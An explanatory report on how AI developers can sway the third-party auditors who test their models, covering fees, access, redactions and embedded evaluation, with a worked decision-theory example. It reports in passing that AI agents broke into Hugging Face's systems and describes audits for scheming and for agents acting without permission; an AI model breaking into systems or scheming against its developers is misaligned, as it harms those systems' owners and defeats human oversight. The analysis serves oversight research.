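# Choosing and paying independent AI auditors whom the developer can influence

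## The regulator, the developer and the auditor

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, and others rely on its conclusions. They may be regulators, insurers, investors or business customers, and they usually want to know whether a system is safe enough to release or keep running. Interest in such audits grew in 2026 after AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) counts the breach among the events behind new calls for independent oversight and sees momentum towards mandatory audits in recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union.

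An auditor helps a regulator only if it can find faults and will report them. The developer can influence both the auditor's ability and its willingness, since it often chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at. A regulator choosing an auditor therefore has to consider how much each candidate can see and how it would behave under pressure from the developer. Most work on that choice comes from statistics, the economics of contracts and research on financial auditing.

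### Audits, in-house tests and government tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities that an audit can combine. Evaluation measures or describes a system or the organisation behind it, for instance by testing how much a model helps with a cyberattack. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The bodies that do this work call themselves evaluators, assessors or auditors. This report calls them all auditors, because the label matters little for the problem of influence.

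"Third party" is a looser term than it sounds. By convention, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, explain, a company's check of its own product is a first-party audit, a check by a contractual counterparty (a government department buying software, say) is a second-party audit, and a check by an ostensibly independent body is a third-party audit. Some people would put a consultant whom the company hires in the last group. Others would not call that external oversight at all, because of who pays. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort auditors by exactly this link: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies and academics. Most third-party audits of algorithms today come from a separate organisation that the audited company pays, according to Ghanem and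 Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*

Developers test their own systems, and nobody has better access to them. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. First, a developer's staff may fail to foresee risks to people outside the company, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the staff work for a firm in a hurry to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, where buyers do not have to take the maker's word, and objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the company or by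 vendors it chooses. "Entirely" slightly overstates the problem given the work of those two institutes, though the American one depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

A government tester has no fee to lose, which removes the most obvious form of influence, but it has other problems. The American institute is now called CAISSI and is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that CAISSI's evaluations of domestic systems concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That leaves out much of what an audit might cover, such as how a company decides that a model is ready. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent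 leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said that CAISSI officials have now been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that somebody could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others think the closeness might bring it prominence and money. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

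Researchers disagree about how much auditing governments should do themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and found public bodies more involved where harms to outsiders were large, risks uncertain, information sensitive and claims costly to verify. They did not measure how well the audits work. They would have public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require looking inside the model, and they think this could take hundreds of staff in the US or the EU. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits under public rules, since governments struggle to hire specialists and to keep up with developers. Under either plan, the regulator would rely on reports written by others for much of its information.

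### What each party knows

The simplest version of the problem has three parties. The developer wants its system approved, whether or not it is safe. The auditor tests the system, reaches a private finding, and sends a report to the regulator. The regulator decides whether to approve the system based only on the report. An honest auditor reports its finding. Influence is anything the developer offers or threatens that makes the report differ from the finding, such as a fee, the next contract, a job, or the loss of access.

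The regulator cannot easily tell when this has happened. The Brydon Review (2019), a British inquiry into company auditing, calls audit a "credence good", meaning that users do not know its true quality when they use it. A report that clears a dangerous system looks the same on the day of approval as one that clears a safe system. An accident may later expose the error, but it may still be hard to tell whether the auditor missed the fault or hid it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a related problem: a growing literature holds that evidence from evaluations is credible only if outsiders can examine models independently, yet developers decide who gets access and in what form.

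The prior probability is the chance, before any audit, that a system is unsafe. A signal is evidence whose likelihood depends on whether the system is safe. Here the signal is either a flag (a finding of "unsafe") or a clear (a finding of "safe"). A flag on a safe system is a false alarm, and a clear on an unsafe system is a missed fault. An experiment, in the statistical sense, is a table that gives the probability of each signal when the system is safe and when it is unsafe.

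If an auditor is honest, the regulator needs only such a table and the prior to work out how far to trust a flag or a clear. If the auditor is under influence, the table is not enough, because it gives the probabilities of findings, while the regulator sees only reports, which may differ from the findings.

### How an unsafe system gets a clear report

An auditor may clear an unsafe system because it is not good enough to find the fault, because the developer deceived it, or because it found the fault and did not report it. People often group these causes under "audit quality" or "independence", but they should be considered separately because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

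Lack of skill amounts to a poor experiment. Weak staff can cause it, and so can meagre resources. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which small neural networks played the auditor, and varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large a network it could use. What helped depended on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For catching large language models in a lie, the first step past the outputs into the model's internal layers was the one that counted, while more data and compute helped modestly. (The classifiers were small ones trained for the purpose, so the pattern may carry over to audits of frontier systems better than the quantities do.)

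Auditors' skill is probably a real constraint. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of services on the British market as unclear, and British providers report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. An independent body can also fail without any bribery if it doesn't test for the right thing. Raji and colleagues recount that before 2019, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups. For years, the tests therefore did not reveal that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

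In falsification, the developer misleads an auditor who may be both able and honest, so that the auditor tests something other than what the developer runs. In another of the simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor has to spot the swap. Access to the model's internals was decisive in that audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and consider the top two not yet feasible. The auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

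Evidence can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a genuine record may cover only part of what happened. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face breach and noted that the evidence it had seen was incomplete. OpenAI then invited it back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A less willing developer could have left the evidence incomplete.

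Suppression means finding a flag but reporting a clear. Accounting researchers have long distinguished it from lack of skill. In 1981 DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) describes this as one of the two most cited definitions. Because the two probabilities multiply, an auditor that discovers 95% of breaches and reports half of those brings 47.5% to light. That is less than the 50% brought to light by an auditor that discovers only half but reports everything it finds.

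Ghanem and Al-Bander model an internal audit of an AI agent to show how fast such losses can compound. A second agent from the same model family does the checking and shares most of the first one's blind spots, and the internal team has a 0.6 probability of reporting. The audit then reveals 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. Both inputs are assumptions, so the figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

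In real audits, it is hard to observe how much each cause contributes. Rajgopal and colleagues examined 141 American enforcement releases and 153 lawsuits over deficient financial audits. The most common allegation was a failure to gather enough competent evidence (200 cases), and 122 cases alleged that the auditor lacked independence from the client. Most cases contained several allegations, and nearly all the lawsuits ended in settlement. An auditor can also lack independence without hiding anything, so the 122 cases did not necessarily all involve suppressed findings.

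The failures overlap a little. An auditor that expects to lose the next contract if it flags a fault can test lightly to avoid finding one, and its report will then contain nothing false. A developer that withholds access makes an honest auditor less able to find faults, and the threat of withholding it may be enough to make a capable auditor less honest. The distinction still matters in practice because better staff and more computing power reduce missed faults but do nothing about suppression. If anything, a more skilled auditor has more findings to suppress.

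### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 0.2. Approving a safe system is worth +1 to the regulator, approving an unsafe one −10, and withholding approval 0.

Without an audit, approving every system would yield an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 per system. The regulator does better by approving none, which yields 0 but blocks every safe system. With these payoffs, approving a system makes sense only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

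Now bring in two auditors. Auditor A flags 95% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. Auditor B flags 80% and 10%. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 of them unsafe, honest auditors would produce these findings:

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Unsafe, cleared (missed fault) | 10 | 40 |
| Safe, flagged (false alarm) | 40 | 80 |
| Safe, cleared | 760 | 720 |

Of the 770 systems that A clears, 10 are unsafe, or 1.3%. For B it is 40 out of 760, or 5.3%. Both figures are under the 9% line, so the regulator should approve on a clear from either auditor. A flag from A raises the chance that the system is unsafe to about 83%, and a flag from B raises it to about 67%, so on a flag it should withhold approval. The value of each auditor to the regulator, per system, is then:

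- Honest A: 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 × (−10) = 0.76 − 0.10 = **0.66**
- Honest B: 0.8 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.20 × (−10) = 0.72 − 0.40 = **0.32**

A perfect auditor would be worth 0.80. Most of A's lead over B comes from missed faults. B lets through 30 more unsafe systems per thousand than A, which lowers its value by 0.30 per system, while its extra false alarms lower it by only 0.04.

So an honest A is worth about twice as much as an honest B. But the calculation assumes that each auditor reports what it finds. If A suppressed every flag and the regulator kept trusting it, the regulator would approve every system and be back at −1.2, far worse off than with B or with no auditor at all. If A suppressed only some flags, the result would be somewhere in between, and the regulator, seeing only reports, might not know where. Should the regulator still prefer A if the developer can influence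 A?

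## How AI developers can influence their auditors today

The answer depends on how much influence a developer is likely to have, so this section describes what developers give auditors and what they could withhold. It covers METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Several have begun or agreed to what the industry calls embedded evaluation, in which an auditor's staff work in the developer's offices and see things that outsiders normally don't, such as models still in training. None of the ties described here is a bribe, and the auditors disclosed many of them.

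### Fees, donations, computing credits and shares

A paid auditor probably cares more about the next contract than about the fee already earned, because the developer can make that contract depend on what the auditor reports.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The same announcement acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs, including having no equity in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture as a whole is probably too big to depend on one AI developer, but its evaluation business might come to depend on Anthropic if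 much of Anthropic's investment went there. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when its clients trust the products.

Repeat work can create a similar incentive, even without a fee. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research has assessed a series of OpenAI's models, and its *Scheming research* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, among them. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on several studies, including a stress test of training meant to stop models from scheming. Under the agreement in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Similarly, METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026.

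METR does not charge for this. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from developers and their staff, including payment for evaluations, as long as it discloses this. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. In 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

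An unrestricted gift sets no conditions on what an AI evaluator publishes, and an Anthropic employee who gives one may well want the evaluator to be tough on Anthropic. Still, few organisations could lose a third of their revenue without cutting staff, and a donor who holds shares in a company may lose money if the evaluator publishes bad news about it. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift, so both percentages leave out gifts from outside investors and from people who left the month before with large shareholdings.

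Developers also give auditors free use of their models. METR receives "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text in which developers measure model use) and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they subsidise its general work. METR's other funding suggests that it could manage without them, but this is hard to judge because METR does not say what they are worth. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

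Equity would give an auditor a direct stake in clearing the developer, and the published rules are fairly strict about it. Anthropic's criterion is one of these rules. Transluce, as an organisation, holds no shares in AI developers, and it recuses any staff member with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Somebody with a large holding in Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI's systems, and would be tempted to report too many faults instead of too few. Transluce treats the recusal rule as a minimum and could go further in such a case.

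### Careers, friendships and shared donors

Money and jobs can also tie an auditor to a developer indirectly. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the ties between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them linked to the effective altruism movement. The charities set up organisations to evaluate the companies, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

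Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluator Guidelight and was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and an AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published every potential conflict in full.

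I'd be wrong to call this evidence of a bad audit,

 and Bak-Coleman does not present it as that. The argument concerns public legitimacy as well as actual influence, and it points to no report that the ties altered. Some of the ties also have an innocent explanation, since few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned at a frontier company. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. A regulator that insisted on auditors with no history in the industry might get less influence but more missed faults.

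The evaluators' published policies address part of the criticism. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It also says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Transluce relies on disclosure and recusal.

These policies are less useful against influence through friendship. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR could not meet the independence standard for financial auditors, who are generally considered to have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

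Embedding could make this worse. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and come to see the company's staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods can delay an auditor's move to a job at a developer, but the auditor may still hope for that job. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but they give the developer a say in who audits it.

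### Continued access

Access may be worth more to an embedded auditor than a fee, because the work is impossible without it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators in September 2026. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

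The pilot's timing shows how access can work like a repeat contract. The six-week pilot starts in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment on broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while it negotiates the next round. It has some protection because it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

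Gyges makes a similar objection to METR's position at Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on this point, since a bank cannot send its supervisor away for writing a critical report.

### Control over publication

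Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person familiar with past dealings said that, to judge a model's risk, evaluators may need information that a lab regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

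Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays the companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said that its existing evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations while a partnership is being established. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluations. It said that it removes confidential information and lets auditors disclose when it has made substantial changes.

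Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. According to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far for behaviour that internal monitoring may have missed. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developer's intentions, Goodfire will study signals inside the models during training, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own safety evaluations.

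| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | At least METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies devices and workspace |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for certain sensitive information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
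| Who may delay or block | Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions | OpenAI may request delays; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger on paper. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, however, get less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public.

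A right to redact can still be very broad in practice. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

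The chair of a House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted version or the omitted information, and acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee is in much the same position as the regulator in the worked example.

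Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that redactions will stay within that limit and expects them to be "a political and commercial question". Outsiders would struggle to tell from the published text who is right, because a redaction could hide either a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

### Whether the ties have changed any reports

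There is no public evidence that any of these auditors found a system unsafe and reported it safe to please a developer. There is evidence of milder effects, most of it from the auditors themselves.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, gives the fullest account of this influence. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also let any participant withdraw silently before approving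 the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

METR names its relationships with the companies as one of the reasons for its omissions, so this counts as a mild form of influence. The report differed somewhat from what METR would otherwise have written, but its main conclusions did not, and METR stands by them. The omissions it describes are small, and leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is often good editing.

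In a second case, from August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Radar Digital, the investigators acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information. They said the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except for exclusions they identified. Comments from the subject of a report can correct mistakes, so the changes may have improved it, but outsiders can't tell without the earlier draft.

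There is also evidence that auditors are willing to criticize developers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR also publicly announced that its staff had found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

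In August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had read the private version, which was worded less confidently. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor intent on pleasing the company would be unlikely to have published that.

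These examples show that METR will criticise developers that it depends on for access. They are weaker evidence about the other auditors, whose embedded work at OpenAI has barely begun, and they don't rule out that an auditor held back something worse.

### What a rule against bribes would miss

A bribe is something of value offered in return for a particular act. A rule against bribes would catch a developer that paid an auditor to clear something it would otherwise have flagged, or promised the lead tester a job for doing so. It would miss nearly all the ties that exist in 2026. An audit fee is lawful even if the auditor hopes for another one. Anthropic's employees gave to Transluce without conditions, and they are not the company. A developer can punish an auditor by letting an agreement lapse, which involves no offer. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions without needing an offer,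 since it already knew that it would want to work with the same companies again.

Banning company funding would go a little further. Transluce would have complied with such a ban in 2025, even though 38% of its revenue came from developers' staff. METR also refuses donations from staff, which leaves free tokens and access as possible sources of influence. Disclosure helps with some of the remaining influence. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, and Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Readers can then consider those conditions when deciding how much to trust a report, but the developer still has power over them.

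Unlike the other channels, control over publication does not require the auditor to give in, because the developer can cut text from an honest auditor's finished report. Addressing this would require a limit on the developer's right to redact, or a regulator with its own right to read the full report.

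## Ranking auditors by how informative their findings are

A regulator can seldom tell how much a developer's money, favours and access would sway an auditor, but it can find out how good the auditor is at spotting faults, for instance by testing it on systems whose faults are already known. One approach to choosing an auditor is therefore to compare candidates by how informative their findings are, without trying to judge their motives.

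In the worked example, an honest A was worth about twice as much as an honest B, but that depended on the assumed chance that a system is unsafe and the assumed harm from approving an unsafe one. Regulators would disagree about both numbers, and an insurer or a hospital relying on the same audit would have its own. Some pairs of auditors can still be ranked without agreement on these numbers, because one auditor is at least as useful as the other to everyone. The statistician David Blackwell worked out which pairs these are.

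### Blackwell's theorem

An auditor's experiment can be written as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each signal. A's matrix, with flags in the first column and clears in the second, has the row (0.95, 0.05) for unsafe systems and (0.05, 0.95) for safe ones. Garbling replaces each signal with a new one drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the old signal but not the true state. Those probabilities form a matrix G, whose rows also each sum to 1. An experiment N is a garbling of an experiment M if N = MG for some such G.

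QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, sets out the theorem in this matrix form. Two statements are equivalent:

- N is a garbling of M.
- Every decision-maker does at least as well with M as with N, whatever its prior, its options and its payoffs.

When they hold, M ranks above N in the Blackwell order. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the equivalence for two states of the world, which is enough for the worked example. The general case was still open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of a more general result by Sherman and Stein and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

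A garbling can't be more useful than the original, because somebody who has M's signal can use G to draw a random replacement and treat it as a signal from N. They get the same results as an N user, and they may do better by using M's signal directly.

It is harder to prove the converse, that somebody would be better off with N if N is not a garbling of M. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does so with a separating hyperplane, roughly as follows. The experiments that can be produced by garbling M form a convex set, since tossing a coin to choose between two garblings is itself a garbling. If N is not in the set, a flat surface separates N from it. The surface has one coefficient for each pair of state and signal, and these coefficients can serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which the available actions are N's signals. Taking the action that matches N's signal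 then earns more than any strategy based on M.

For auditors A and B, the proof takes two equations. Let x be the probability of reporting a flag after A's flag, and y the probability of reporting a flag after A's clear. To reproduce B's flag rates, they must satisfy:

- Unsafe systems: 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.80
- Safe systems: 0.05x + 0.95y = 0.10

The solution is x = 0.755/0.90 ≈ 0.839 and y = 0.055/0.90 ≈ 0.061. Both are between 0 and 1, so they are possible probabilities, and B is a garbling of A. A is not a garbling of B, because rebuilding A from B would require a flag probability of 1.21 when B flags and −0.08 when B clears.

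Blackwell also gave a quicker test for experiments with two states and two signals. Experiment M ranks above experiment N if M's signals move the probability at least as far in both directions. In the worked example, a flag from A raises the probability to 83%, compared with 67% for B, and a clear from A lowers it to 1.3%, compared with 5.3% for B. A therefore ranks above B, and would with any other prior.

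So a regulator can choose between an honest A and an honest B without deciding how bad an accident would be. It can also ignore most of its other evidence, since Blackwell proved that the ranking holds when the user combines each experiment with the same independent evidence. The ranking doesn't show whether A is worth a higher fee, because it doesn't measure how much better A is.

### Why many pairs have no ranking

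In some families of auditors, any two can be ranked by how informative their findings are. *Audit the Auditors* (2026), an economic model of auditing, includes an auditor that learns the truth with probability q and otherwise learns nothing. An auditor with a higher q always ranks above one with a lower q, because it can imitate the other by throwing away some of its findings at random. An auditor with a q of 0.8, for example, can imitate one with a q of 0.6 by throwing away a quarter.

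Most comparisons don't give a clear ranking. Suppose auditor C flags only 70% of unsafe systems but just 1% of safe ones. Its flags are more convincing than A's but its clears are less reassuring, so neither ranks above the other. The regulator in the worked example should choose A, since C would be worth only 0.19 to it. But a regulator that must be 90% sure a system is unsafe before ordering it off the market could not act on a flag from A, which would make it only 83% sure. It could act on a flag from C, which would make it 95% sure.

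The trouble grows with the number of states, and AI systems can fail in many ways. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives an example about monitoring an AI agent that either behaves honestly or deviates in one of two ways, each with probability one third. Monitors P and Q each send one of two signals. The chance of the first signal is:

| | Honest | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
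| Monitor P | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Monitor Q | 1/2 | 2/5 | 11/15 |

An evaluator sees the signal and either lets the agent continue or audits it. The evaluator gets 2 for letting an honest agent continue, 1 for auditing an agent that has deviated in either way, and 0 for a wrong choice.

With P, continuing scores 2 × 1/2 = 1 after either signal, and auditing scores 1/5 + 4/5 = 1. The evaluator is therefore indifferent, and its expected payoff is (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, the same as it could get without a monitor. With Q, auditing scores higher after the first signal (2/5 + 11/15 = 17/15, against 1 for continuing), and continuing scores higher after the second (1, against 3/5 + 4/15 = 13/15 for auditing). The expected payoff is (17/15 + 1)/3 = 32/45, or about 0.71.

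P is better than Q at telling the two deviations apart. An evaluator who already knew that the agent had deviated and had to guess how would be right 80% of the time with P and 67% with Q. But P is useless for telling either deviation from honesty when the two deviations are equally likely. Repetition doesn't produce a ranking either. Liu proved that no number of independent runs makes P rank above Q, although P meets all the conditions that earlier researchers had conjectured would be enough in large samples.

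An auditor that is better at recognising every kind of fault may still not rank above its rival. In another of Liu's examples, one monitor correctly identifies the first fault with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, and otherwise reports at random. For a weaker monitor, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.1. To imitate the weaker monitor, the stronger one would have to relabel many of its reports of the second fault. That would make its reports of the first fault less informative, and it is only slightly more accurate than the weaker monitor on that fault. So the weaker monitor must be more useful for at least one decision.

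Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, calls Blackwell's comparison very restrictive for this reason. Xia and *Elicitability* (2025) use weaker orders, which rank more pairs by comparing the incentives that the information can support. When Blackwell's comparison does rank a pair, as it does A and B, the result is hard to dispute. But the ranking still assumes that the auditors report what they find.

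### What suppression does to the ranking

Suppose the developer gets A to suppress a share s of its flags, chosen without regard to whether the system is unsafe. A then reports a flag on 0.95(1 − s) of unsafe systems and 0.05(1 − s) of safe ones. This suppression multiplies the matrix for A's experiment by one with rows (1 − s, s) and (0, 1), which is a garbling, so A's reports can never be more informative than its findings.

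A's flags stay as convincing as before, because suppression removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. Its clears get worse, because suppressed flags are now among them. To stay above B in the order, A needs its clears to be at least as reassuring as B's, which means that the ratio of clears on unsafe systems to clears on safe systems can't be higher:

(0.05 + 0.95s) / (0.95 + 0.05s) ≤ 0.20 / 0.90

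Auditor A ranks above an honest auditor B until A suppresses more than about 17% of its flags (s = 0.1716).

The regulator in the worked example changes its choice slightly later. If it approves every system that A clears, the value per system is

0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05s) − 10 × 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95s) = 0.66 − 1.86s.

This falls to B's 0.32 at s = 0.34/1.86 ≈ 0.18, and to zero at s = 0.66/1.86 ≈ 0.35. Beyond that, a system that A clears still has a more than 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe. The regulator should then approve nothing, so A is worthless to it. If the regulator doesn't know about the suppression and keeps approving systems that A clears, it does worse on average than if it approved nothing.

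| | Unsafe systems cleared, per 1,000 audited | Share of cleared systems that are unsafe | Value if the regulator approves on a clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, s = 0 | 10 | 1.3% | 0.66 |
| A, s = 0.1 | 29 | 3.7% | 0.47 |
| A, s = 0.2 | 48 | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| A, s = 0.3 | 67 | 8.0% | 0.10 |
| A, s = 0.4 | 86 | 10.0% | −0.08 |
| Honest B | 40 | 5.3% | 0.32 |

Between 17% and 18%, this regulator still prefers A because A raises fewer false alarms, though a regulator less concerned about blocking safe systems would already have switched to B. But B never ranks above A unless A suppresses everything. For example, a regulator that must be 75% sure before it suspends a system already in use can't act on a flag from B, which makes it only 67% sure. Even if A suppresses half its flags, the regulator can act on the ones A reports, because each still makes it 83% sure.

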